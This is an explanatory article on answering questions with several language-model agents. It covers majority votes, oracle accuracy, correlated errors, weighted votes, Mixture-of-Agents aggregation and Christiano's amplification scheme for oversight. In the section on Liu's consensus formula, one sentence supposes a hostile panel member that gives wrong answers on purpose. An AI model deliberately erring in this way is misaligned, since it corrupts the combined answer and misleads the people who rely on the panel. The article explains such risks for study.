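# Answering a question with several AI agents: ensembles, meta-agents and their relation to amplification

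## What does it mean to answer one question with several agents?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. A person can put the same question to one model several times, or to several different models, and combine the replies into a single answer. Another model may combine the replies, and it may also decide beforehand what to ask. People build such systems hoping to be right more often than one model working alone, or to answer questions that one model can't answer at all. This sometimes works, but the combined answer can also be worse than a single model's, or the same at several times the price.

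A *sub-agent* is one model call, one copy of a model or one person whose output a system combines with other outputs to answer a question. An *ensemble* is a group of sub-agents that all receive the same question and whose answers are combined into one. The *aggregator* is the part that combines them, such as a vote-counting rule or a language model. A *meta-agent* decides what to ask the sub-agents and how to use their replies. The word "agent" is used loosely here, since a sub-agent may only answer once. The sub-agents can also be identical. Three calls to the same model count as three sub-agents, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and the replies vary.

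### One question, three constructions

*Capability amplification* (2016), a post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, uses the question "Which is more water-soluble, table salt or table sugar?" as its worked example. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

The simplest construction is a vote. Suppose three sub-agents receive the question, and two answer "sugar" while one answers "salt". The aggregator counts the answers and returns "sugar", ignoring any reasons the sub-agents gave.

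Suppose three sub-agents are asked whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water. The first answers "sugar" without giving a reason, the second answers "salt, since as much as 360 grams of it will dissolve in a litre", and the third answers "sugar, about 2 kilograms per litre". A model that reads these replies in full can notice that the second sub-agent's figure, compared with the third's, counts against the second's conclusion. It can then write that sugar is between five and six times as soluble as salt, which none of the three said.

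Christiano's version is harder, because his weak agent replies "I don't know" to the whole question. A vote among a hundred copies of that agent also gives "I don't know", and a model that reads the hundred replies can use only its own knowledge. A meta-agent instead asks the weak agent smaller questions. In the post, a person with a time limit of twenty seconds plays the meta-agent. The person first asks how to quantify water-solubility, and the agent replies that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt and how much sugar will dissolve in a litre, in two separate questions, and the agent replies 360 grams and 2 kilograms. From these replies, the person answers that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt.

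The weak agent could supply every fact in that answer, but it lacked the plan of comparing two measurements, which came from the person. Christiano goes on to describe a "leader" that is just another copy of the weak agent and can create further copies and question them, so in principle a meta-agent need not be cleverer than its sub-agents. The salt example doesn't show whether such a leader would think of the right sub-questions.

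The vote and the reading model both rely on *redundancy*: several sub-agents get the same question, so the system can outvote a wrong answer or catch it by comparing replies. The meta-agent relies on *decomposition*, splitting a question into sub-questions for different sub-agents. A redundant system can lose one reply and still answer, but a system that decomposes the question needs every part. It can't make the comparison without the figure for sugar, for example. A system can also do both, for instance by asking each sub-question three times and taking a vote.

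### Selection, synthesis and oracle accuracy

An aggregator can return one of the answers it was given (*selection*) or write a new answer after reading them (*synthesis*). A majority vote is selection, and so is having a model read every answer and pick the best. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, makes nearly the same distinction among methods that work on finished answers. Some choose a single response, while others choose a few good ones and give them to a model that writes a new text. The choice often depends on the kind of question. Voting suits questions whose answers can be matched and counted, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. For free text, where no two replies are identical, *Ensemble Learning for Large Language Models in Text and Code Generation* (2025) describes prompting a model to merge the outputs.

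Selection has a ceiling. If every sub-agent is wrong, no rule for choosing among their answers can be right. *Oracle accuracy* is the share of questions on which at least one sub-agent is right, and it is the best score that any selection rule could reach. Take three sub-agents, A, B and C, and ten yes-or-no questions:

| Sub-agents with the right answer | Questions | Majority vote | Perfect selection |
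|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 | right | right |
| A and B | 2 | right | right |
| A and C | 2 | right | right |
| B and C | 2 | right | right |
| A only | 1 | wrong | right |
| none | 1 | wrong | wrong |

A gets seven questions right, B and C get six each, and the vote gets eight. Oracle accuracy is nine out of ten, because a perfect chooser would have picked A's answer on the question where B and C outvoted it. All three sub-agents got the remaining question wrong. If they had instead all got only the same seven questions right, the best single agent, the vote and the perfect chooser would all have scored seven.

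The word "oracle" signals that nobody can run this chooser in practice, because it needs an answer key. The oracle figure is the share of questions on which at least one answer was correct. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a study of financial reasoning, calls its own oracle ceiling "nondeployable". The figure is useful for measuring how many available correct answers a real aggregator fails to select, which can be a lot. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) put the same questions to seven published models. The best model was right on 95.3% of the questions and at least one of the seven was right on 99.8%, but a vote that returned the most common answer was right on only 88.6%. Votes without a winner explain only a small part of the shortfall. On the 97.3% of questions where the vote produced an answer, that answer was right 91.1% of the time.

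Oracle accuracy depends on where the errors fall as well as on how many there are, so better sub-agents can make a worse team. *SpecLook* (2026) reports an example with two models, the Scout and the Overseer. When the Overseer answered from the same glimpse of the input as the Scout, it got 204 more questions right than before. But more of its mistakes were on questions the Scout also got wrong, so the number of questions that at least one of them got right fell by 26, and the combined answer was right on 33 fewer. For a pair of models, *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) expresses oracle accuracy as the accuracy of the better model plus the share of questions that the weaker one gets right and the better one gets wrong.

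Sub-agents can also reach a high oracle accuracy by chance. Ten sub-agents that flip a coin on every yes-or-no question have an oracle accuracy of 99.9%, since all ten are wrong together on only about one question in a thousand, but their answers contain no information that an aggregator could use. Real models fall somewhere between random guessers and specialists. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) offers statistical tests for whether a gap between the best model and the oracle reflects specialisation or chance.

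Synthesis can in principle exceed the ceiling, because it can produce a correct answer when all the original answers were wrong. Some voting schemes can do this too, by adding up probabilities instead of counting final answers. Suppose one model puts 50% on option A and 40% on B, while another puts 50% on C and 40% on B. B has the highest total, though neither model would have chosen it. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* finds that such corrections are negligible in practice.

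*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested full synthesis. Three current models answered 100 long research questions, a fourth combined their answers, and another language model graded everything against a list of criteria for each question. The combined text scored higher than the best of the three answers on 42 questions, which selecting one of those answers could never do. On average, however, it scored 1.36 points below an oracle that always picked the best single answer. Its gains came almost entirely from combining points scattered across the three answers. It made 21 of the 933 desirable points that all three had missed.

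### More capable, or less often wrong

Combining agents may help in two ways. It may let the system do what one copy of the agent cannot, as in the salt example. Christiano calls building such a system *capability amplification*. It may also lower the probability of a bad answer to a question that one copy could usually handle, which is *reliability amplification*. Decomposition mostly serves the first aim and redundancy the second, but the two aims conflict because of how error probabilities combine.

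In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) studied electrical and nervous networks, including a component that takes a majority of three inputs. If the component fails with probability ε and each input is wrong with probability at most η, the output is in general wrong with probability at most ε + 3η, so errors can accumulate from one step to the next. The bound falls to ε + 3η² in the special case where the three inputs are supposed to carry the same message and their errors are independent.

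If η is 10% and we assume a component that never fails, three sub-agents that answer the same question and then vote will get it wrong 2.8% of the time. If they instead answer three different sub-questions, all of which the final answer needs, at least one of their answers will be wrong 27.1% of the time. Splitting a hard question this way makes it answerable, but it nearly triples the chance that something in the answer is wrong, compared with the 10% error rate of a single sub-agent.

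These numbers both come from extreme cases. Many answers stay correct when one part is wrong. For example, the verdict "sugar" would be false only if the figure for salt were too low by a factor of more than five. The vote's 2.8% assumes that failures are independent, and von Neumann himself called the opposite assumption, that failures depend on one another, "a good deal more realistic". *Error correlation* is the degree to which sub-agents fail on the same questions. The seven models in *Wavering Oracles* had an average pairwise error correlation of 0.285, where independent errors would give zero.

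Voting can also reduce capability. If one of seven sub-agents solves a hard problem and the other six make the same mistake, the wrong answer wins the vote. The seven-model vote, for example, scored 6.7 points lower overall than its best member.

### Where the constructions come from

In lectures given in January 1952 and published in 1956, von Neumann proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and trusting the result that most of them produced. Machine learning researchers took up the idea with classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Dietterich's review *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (2000) defined an ensemble as a set of classifiers that vote on each new case, and required that each do better than random guessing and that they make different errors. In his 2016 posts, Christiano was instead looking for a way to define good behaviour for AI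 systems more able than the people in charge of them, and he cared more about decomposition than about votes. Large language models made redundancy very easy to try. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many lines of reasoning from one model and kept the most common final answer, with no extra training and no second model. They called this a kind of "self-ensemble".

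Christiano's work is why these constructions matter for controlling AI systems as well as for test scores. *Amplification* is any procedure that uses copies of an agent to build a slower system that is better than the agent. Christiano imagined an agent that needs one second per task and an amplified version that may take a day. *Distillation* then trains one model to reproduce the slow system's answers directly. The hope is to get "a faster, automated version" of the slow system, in the words of *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme.

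Using several agents can help with oversight by providing a training signal for tasks that people can neither perform nor judge. Developers usually train a model on examples or judgements from people, which doesn't work for such tasks. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls these tasks "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. It proposes that a person answer hard questions with the help of several copies of the model, by choosing sub-questions and combining the replies. The model then learns from those answers, and its improved copies help with the next round. The person never has to judge a finished answer to a question far beyond them. This works only if several copies together solve problems better than one copy does. Otherwise, the model is trained on answers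 no better than its own.

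## When does a vote among agents beat a single agent?

A majority vote is the simplest way to try to get a better answer from several agents than from one. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority of jurors is more reliable than one juror, and his result still describes the best case for a vote among language models.

### Independent agents

Condorcet's *jury theorem* assumes a question with two possible answers and an odd number of voters, each independently right with the same probability p. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right, with probability p³, or if exactly two are, with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any of the three could be the one who errs. At p = 0.6 these come to 0.216 and 0.432, so the vote is right with probability 0.648. For n voters, the probability is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k above n/2, where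 C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

| Agents voting | Each right with probability 0.6 | Each right with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 |
| 101 | about 0.98 | about 0.02 |

Adding agents improves the vote's accuracy slowly. Ten extra agents add fifteen percentage points, and near-certainty takes about a hundred. When each agent is more often wrong than right, adding agents makes the vote less accurate, and a hundred and one agents will almost certainly choose the wrong answer.

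When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote can be right even if each agent is right less than half the time. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) prove in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that as the number of independent calls grows, the vote settles on the answer a single call is most likely to give. If an agent is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are spread over six alternatives at 10% each, a large enough vote will pick the right answer. If it instead gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a large enough vote will pick that wrong answer.

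Self-consistency, which takes a vote among repeated samples from one model, is a case of this. The samples are generated separately, so on any one question they are independent, and taking more of them brings the result closer to the answer the model gives most often. This reduces the effect of random errors. If a model makes an arithmetic mistake on a third of its attempts, and a different one each time, it will do better with ten samples than with one. But if it usually recalls the wrong formula, most of the ten samples will use that formula.

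### Easy and hard questions together

A real set of questions usually includes some where the model's most likely answer is right and some where it is wrong. Suppose an agent is right with probability 0.9 on half of a set of two-option questions and 0.4 on the other half.

| Agents voting | Easy half | Hard half | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.662 |
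| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.654 |
| 11 | 0.9997 | 0.247 | 0.623 |
| as many as you like | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

As more agents vote, the score rises slightly, then falls and does not recover. Adding two agents can change a verdict only if the existing vote was decided by a single ballot. On the easy half of the questions, such close votes are rare and soon disappear, so adding agents beyond the first few gains little. On the hard half, they stay common for much longer, and adding agents turns more of them into wrong answers. Going from three agents to five gains 1.9 points on the easy questions and loses 3.5 on the hard ones.

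Chen and colleagues described this rise and fall in 2024. Votes among calls to one model were already standard practice by then, and Google had reported a record score for Gemini Ultra from a vote over 32 calls. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. On 500 claims to be checked against evidence, accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of calls went from 2 to 1,000. For one easy claim, 67% of calls gave the right verdict. For a hard one, 34% gave the right verdict and 56% gave the same wrong one. The winning shares of 67% and 56% are fairly close, so it is hard to tell from the vote count whether a question is easy or hard. The problem remained when the model discarded answers it judged wrong before the vote.

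For the two-level case they also derive the best number of calls. If α is the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the agent's accuracies on the easy and the hard ones, the optimum (when the curve has a peak) is

K* = 2 ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

The example above gives 2.8, which rounds to the three agents in the table. Any given set contains fewer hard questions for a better model, but the mechanism still applies as long as the model's most likely answer is wrong on some of them.

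### Correlated errors

If eleven agents that each score 0.65 erred independently over the question set, their vote would score 0.851, but in this example it scores 0.623. The calls are independent on any given question, but over the whole set the agents tend to fail on the same questions. Two agents are both wrong on 18.5% of the questions, compared with about 12% if their errors were independent. The error correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is the correlation between two agents' errors over the questions, with a wrong answer coded as 1 and a right answer as 0. It is 0.27 in this example and would be 1 for agents that always failed together.

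The *effective number* of agents is the number of independent agents whose average would have the same variance as that of the correlated agents. If n independent estimates each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair correlates at ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, so the effective number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Fifteen agents at ρ = 0.3 therefore count as about 2.9, and adding more agents cannot raise the count above 1/ρ, or 3.3. The formula is exact for averages but can overstate the benefit of a vote. In the mixed example, eleven agents count as 2.9. Three independent agents with an accuracy of 0.65 would score 0.718 by majority, but the actual vote scores lower than a single agent.

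Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured the correlation ρ for three kinds of panel on five benchmarks. The average was 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for differently sized models of one family, and 0.47 for four models from different developers. By the formula, thirty-two samples of one model count as 1.4 agents and the four different models as 1.7. Both gains are small, but using different models helps more than sampling one model repeatedly.

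The best test of the averaging argument uses questions with numerical answers, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into the model's average error on that question, which all its answers share, and a remainder specific to each answer. The remainders were uncorrelated between agents on a team, as expected from separate calls, but the shared error made up a median 90.6% of the variance. At ρ = 0.906, thirty agents are equivalent to about 1.1 independent agents, and teams of thirty reduced a single agent's error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question,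 the reduction would have been 74–79%.

Making the agents disagree more didn't help. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, for four of the models. The spread of answers more than quadrupled, but the team's error changed by about 1% at most. Mixing different models helped somewhat. Teams drawn from five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of just one of those models, but none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. These results come from small and medium-sized open models with extended reasoning switched off, so they are weak evidence of how large the shared part is in a frontier model.

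### A formula for consensus

Agents can fail together and still give different wrong answers, so the correlation between their errors isn't enough to predict the result of a vote. Liu describes a panel by three quantities: the members' mean accuracy a, their error correlation ρ, and the probability s that a member who is wrong gives the popular wrong answer rather than one of its own. In the model, each problem has its own probability that a member will solve it. Liu draws these probabilities from a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with mean a and a spread chosen to produce the correlation ρ.

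This yields the share of problems on which all M members give the same wrong answer. Liu calls it the *shared-error floor*:

floor = sᴹ × the product, for j from 0 to M − 1, of ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), where k = 1/ρ − 1.

For three members with a = 0.7, ρ = 0.3 and s = 0.5, k is 2.33 and the three factors in the product are 0.30, 0.51 and 0.62. The first is the chance that one member is wrong. The second is the chance that another is wrong once one has failed, which is higher because the first failure is evidence that the problem is hard. The third is higher again for the same reason. All three members fail on 9.5% of problems, and in an eighth of those cases (s³ = 0.125) they all give the popular wrong answer, so the floor is 0.012. With independent errors, all three would fail on 2.7% of problems and the floor would be 0.003. When all three give the same wrong answer, the panel looks exactly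 as it does when it is unanimous and right, so no rule based on agreement can detect the error. The formula also assumes that members err by accident, whereas a hostile member would err on purpose.

On seven benchmarks, Liu's predictions of the panel's accuracy were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, which is good for a formula whose inputs were not fitted to the result. That figure comes from a version that replaces s with the measured shares of up to six common wrong answers. With the single s, the average error was 5.5 points. Measuring a, ρ and s requires questions with known answers. The accuracy formula also counts every tie as a win for the right answer. For the three-member panel above, it gives 0.861, whereas breaking ties at random would give about 0.775. This may be part of why the formula predicts too high an accuracy on the hardest problems, though Liu attributes those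 errors to the simplified treatment of difficulty.

The floor varies widely by subject. Liu's four-model panel was never unanimously wrong on the sixty competition problems of AIME, an American mathematics examination. It was unanimously wrong on 3% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, a set of general-knowledge questions with ten options. The GPQA rate is low partly because the panel rarely agreed. It was unanimous on only 26 of the 198 questions, and six of those answers were marked wrong. Two of the six were right answers in an unexpected format. In the other four, the models shared a habit, such as reporting an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. Full agreement was much better evidence of a right answer on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, where the panel was unanimous on 85% of the problems and right on 99.5%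 of those.

Checking for agreement early can also reduce the number of model calls. Liu put every problem to two models first and used the other two only when the first pair disagreed. If the first pair agrees, the other two can at most produce a tie, so leaving them out loses little. This method matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.2 on the 2024 AIME.

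### Choosing among twelve candidates

Liu's main experiment tests how well a panel can choose among existing answers. One model, Qwen3-235B, wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem. Self-consistency returned the most common answer among the twelve. For the "jury" method, three other models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates. The system then returned the candidate answer that matched the most jurors' answers, breaking ties by how often each answer appeared among the twelve. The last column gives the oracle accuracy of the twelve candidates.

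| Benchmark | Problems | Self-consistency | Jury | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |

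The jury came out ahead on all seven benchmarks. It also did at least as well as four trained scoring models on the four benchmarks where Liu compared them. The OlympiadBench result is the most reliable because it combines a large sample with a seven-point gain. The twenty-point gain on AIME 2024 is a difference of six problems out of thirty.

This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and some of its numbers are odd. Qwen3-235B solves 95% of MATH-500 but only a third of GPQA, where guessing among four options would score a quarter. Liu says the GPQA answers were marked by comparing option letters, but two of the "unanimous errors" were correct answers marked wrong only because of their wording, which couldn't happen if only letters were compared. The models may not have been shown the options, in which case the GPQA figures aren't comparable with anyone else's.

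The comparison with self-consistency also mixes two advantages, because the jurors are more varied than repeated samples of Qwen and may also be more accurate. In a panel that answered AIME 2024 directly, removing Claude and Kimi cut accuracy from 70% to 50%, while removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%. To separate the two effects, Liu compared mixed panels with repeated samples of each of the same four models, averaging the results over the four so that member accuracy was equal. The mixed panels were still 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024, but the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. The evidence that variety helps when accuracy is held equal therefore comes mostly from one set of thirty problems, although the measured correlations also suggest that it helps.

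### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark published in October 2026, appears to contradict all this. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help and that no unsupervised rule can recover what the models collectively know, but testing one rule cannot establish the second claim.

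Whether the vote helped depends on the comparison. The fifteen models averaged 74.6%, so the vote was nearly ten points better than a model picked at random. It beat eleven of the fifteen but lost to the top four. Liu's jury was compared with an easier baseline, one model's vote among its own samples, and Liu concedes that a panel of very unequal members doesn't beat its strongest one. So the two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. A person who already knows which model is best for Colombian law should use that model, but finding out requires questions with known answers, which a vote doesn't need.

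Accuracies on the Colombian questions ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and a small calculation shows why such a wide spread can hurt a vote. Suppose three agents independently answer a two-option question, and the strong agent is right with probability p while the two weaker ones are each right with probability q. The vote corrects the strong agent when it is wrong and both weaker agents are right, which has probability (1 − p)q². The vote overrules a right answer from the strong agent when both weaker agents are wrong, which has probability p(1 − q)². The vote beats the strong agent only if the first probability is larger than the second, which means that (q/(1 − q))² must exceed p/(1 − p). If the strong agent is right 90% of the time, the other two must each be right more than 75% of the time. The vote is right 92.8% of the time if the weaker agents are at 80%, and 86.8% of the time if they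 are at 70%.

Inequality is only part of the explanation, since many mediocre agents can still produce an accurate vote if their errors are independent. Fifteen independent agents, each with an accuracy of 74.6%, would reach 98% by majority vote even with only two options. The actual vote reached 84.3%, so the models' errors were far from independent. The question format may also matter. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, whereas a wrong answer to a competition problem can be almost any number, so the wrong votes can scatter and a right answer given by a minority of the panel can still be the most common one.

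### Do stronger models err more alike?

If better models make more similar mistakes, votes will become less useful as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, regardless of company. The regression on the four-option questions predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time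 when both are wrong.

These figures measure agreement on the wrong answer when both models are wrong, so they bear more on Liu's s than on ρ. Two models could score high here while rarely failing on the same question. A less alarming explanation for part of the trend is that the questions accurate models still miss may be the ones with an unusually tempting option or a mistake in the answer key. All fifteen models missed the same five Colombian questions. Manrique and colleagues class one of these as ambiguous and another as a matter of contested doctrine, and a third depended on a document that the prompt didn't include.

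Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues, working at the same time, found the same tendency with a different measure, which adjusts for accuracy and takes account of the probabilities that models assign to each option. The agreement between the two measures makes the trend harder to dismiss as an artefact, though neither study covers the models of 2026. Liu tested a panel that included the more recent Claude Opus 4.8, and it again beat self-consistency on the benchmarks with room for improvement. But that panel was choosing among Qwen's solutions, so the result shows that strong models can sort a weaker model's answers and leaves open whether they can correct one another.

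Variety alone doesn't justify filling a panel with weak models. In the Fermi study, the error of a five-model team had a correlation of 0.98 with the average error of its members, and hardly any relation to how strongly the members' errors correlated with each other. Liu measured how much each panel gained over its best member, and found that lower correlation went with larger gains. Both results can be true because the members' accuracy affects the level a vote starts from, while their variety affects how much the vote improves on it.

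### Weighting the votes

When agents differ in accuracy, an obvious remedy is to give the better ones' votes more weight. If the agents are independent and the question has two answers that are equally likely beforehand, probability theory determines the best weights. A vote from an agent with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p/(1 − p). The factors from independent agents multiply, so their logarithms add. The best rule therefore gives each agent the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), called its *log-odds*, and returns the answer with the larger total. An agent at 90% gets a weight of 2.20, one at 75% gets 1.10 and one at 60% gets 0.41. Two agents at 75% exactly balance one at 90%, which is the threshold from the three-agent calculation. An agent that only guesses gets zero, and one at 40% gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other answer.

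These weights are wrong when agents' errors are correlated. Two agents that always answer alike should share a single weight, but the rule gives each of them a full one. Liu weighted the jurors by their accuracy and found no benefit, with results within 1.1 points of the unweighted vote on every benchmark. However, this tested only a mild form of the idea, because weights based on accuracy differ less than weights based on log-odds. An agent at 90% accuracy counts one and a half times as much as an agent at 60% when weighted by accuracy, but more than five times as much when weighted by log-odds.

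*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) offers better evidence. Fifteen models estimated the probability that statements from a prediction market would come true. One simple way to combine such estimates is to convert each into log-odds, take the average and convert back. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.6 then give 0.79, where a plain average gives 0.75. Adding the log-odds, as one would for independent evidence, always favours the same side as averaging them but with more confidence. Douven compared log-odds averaging and other simple averages with a logistic regression, which learns one weight per model from past questions. After training on 160 questions, the regression forecast 94 later ones more accurately than any single model or simple average. A neural network did about equally well, so the gain seems to come from weighting the models rather than from a more elaborate method.

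The weights depend on a track record, which can be misleading. Some of the 160 training questions had been settled before some models' training data ended, so those models could have seen the outcomes. The large commercial models led the small ones by 35.8% on the earlier questions, but by 8.9% on questions settled after every model's training data ended.

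## What can a model that reads all the answers add to a vote?

A vote, weighted or not, uses only the sub-agents' final answers and discards their reasoning. Suppose three sub-agents add up a bill whose items are 40, 25 and 30. One misreads the last item as 33 and answers 98, another misreads the middle item as 20 and answers 90, and the third misreads the first item as 45 and answers 100. All three totals are wrong, so a vote can't pick the right one. A model that reads the working can take the amount that two of the three sub-agents agree on for each item and add these amounts to get 95.

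A vote also passes over a correct minority, however good its argument is, and has nothing to count when the answers are free text.

### Picking the most typical answer

The smallest change to a vote is to keep the majority principle but have a model judge which answers agree. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) samples several responses, puts them all into one prompt and asks the model to select the most consistent one. For one open-ended question, no two responses matched exactly, and the model chose the response whose named items appeared most often in the others. The method also applies to summaries and to code that the system can't run.

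Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, report that having a model read and compare all the answers loses accuracy on short-answer benchmarks, where counting already works. The model's comparison can also be cursory. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) shows a model checking the answers to an arithmetic problem step by step but going straight to a verdict on a set of programs. Instead of having a model read the answers, Oh and Lee's method uses learned numerical summaries of the responses to select the one most consistent in meaning with the rest, which adds at most 0.9% to the running time.

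The model is still selecting from the sub-agents' answers, and it favours the typical one. If most sub-agents make the same mistake, the model will usually return that mistake, as a vote would.

### Mixture-of-Agents

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, let the aggregator write a new answer. Their system has three layers. In the first, six different models, called proposers, answer the question without seeing one another's replies. In the second, the same six models each receive the question and all six replies in a prompt, and each writes a new answer. In the third, a single model receives the question and the six new answers and writes the reply that the user sees. One question takes thirteen model calls, and none of the models needs extra training.

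The prompt tells the model to evaluate the responses critically, because some may be biased or incorrect, and to write a refined, accurate and comprehensive answer instead of copying the given ones. So each layer after the first is meant to criticise the previous layer's answers as well as merge them.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each reply with a reference reply written by GPT-4, and the score is how often the judge prefers the tested reply, adjusted for length. Six open models, the best of which scored 51.3% alone, reached 65.1% together, while GPT-4o scored 57.5%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the score measures GPT-4's preferences rather than correctness. A cheaper version with two layers and a smaller aggregator scored 59.3%, and Wang and colleagues say that the first round of merging helps most.

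The aggregator did clearly worse when it had to pick the best of the six replies instead of writing its own. But its written answers tended to resemble the replies that GPT-4 rated highest, so it was partly selecting even when it wrote. In one case, a user wanted to talk about the song "Smooth". The aggregator, Qwen1.5-110B, kept much of its own earlier reply and added a fact from each of two other models, that the song was a collaboration with Santana and that it had spent twelve weeks at number one. GPT-4's preference score was 0.99 for the merged answer and 0.35 for Qwen's own first reply. One of the other proposers had already scored 0.99, so merging improved on Qwen's reply but not on the best one.

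Answering well and merging answers well were partly separate abilities. The system scored 63.8% when WizardLM proposed answers and Qwen1.5-110B merged them, the best result for any proposer. When WizardLM merged the replies of all six models, the system scored only 52.9%, compared with 61.3% when Qwen merged them.

### Several models or one model several times

Wang and colleagues credited part of the gain to using different models. With two layers, six different proposers scored 61.3%, while six samples from one model scored 56.7%. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. They sampled WizardLM, the strongest of the six models, six times and gave the samples to the same aggregator. This version, which they call Self-MoA, scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the six-model mixture in their comparison.

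Li and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiment sampled a weaker model, and the earlier paper's figures support them. The paper reports a score of 56.7% with Qwen1.5-110B as proposer, the same as for repeated sampling. With WizardLM as proposer, the score is 63.8%, which is higher than the mixture's 61.3%.

To find out what matters more, Li and colleagues built over 70 teams of six proposers by combining three smaller models and varying the sampling temperature. They measured a team's quality q as the average accuracy of its members, and its diversity d by the *Vendi score*, which is roughly the number of distinct answers among the six. They then fitted the accuracy of the final answer as

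t = αq + βd + γ,

with q and d rescaled so that α and β give the change in accuracy, in points, for one standard deviation of each.

| Benchmark | Quality (α) | Diversity (β) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| CRUX (working out what short programs do) | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Both numbers are positive on every benchmark, so more diversity helps at a given level of quality. But adding a different model usually means adding a worse one. On CRUX, a team that loses one standard deviation of quality needs 3.2 standard deviations of extra diversity to make up for it, and on MMLU it needs 1.4.

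Mixing is therefore most likely to help when the models are about equally good and have different strengths. Li and colleagues tested this by pooling the three benchmarks, since each of the three models was best on a different one. Two mixtures beat repeated samples of the best all-round model, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 points. A system that knew which benchmark each question came from, and sampled the best model for that benchmark, did better than any mixture. In another test, they merged thirty samples of one model and then added a second model's answers. Adding a model of similar accuracy raised the score by about 2%, while adding one that was five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5%.

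The experiments also show that a weak aggregator can lower accuracy. The mathematics specialist solved 69.6% of the MATH problems alone. When a general model of the same size merged the specialist's samples, accuracy fell to 68.4%, and all thirteen mixtures merged by that general model scored lower still. When the specialist merged its own samples, it solved 69.8%, barely more than it did alone.

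### Training the aggregator

In all these systems, the aggregator is an ordinary model following a prompt. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, instead trained an aggregator, AggLM. They started from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. AggLM reads a problem and eight candidate solutions, with an instruction that any, all or none of them may be correct, and writes a final solution.

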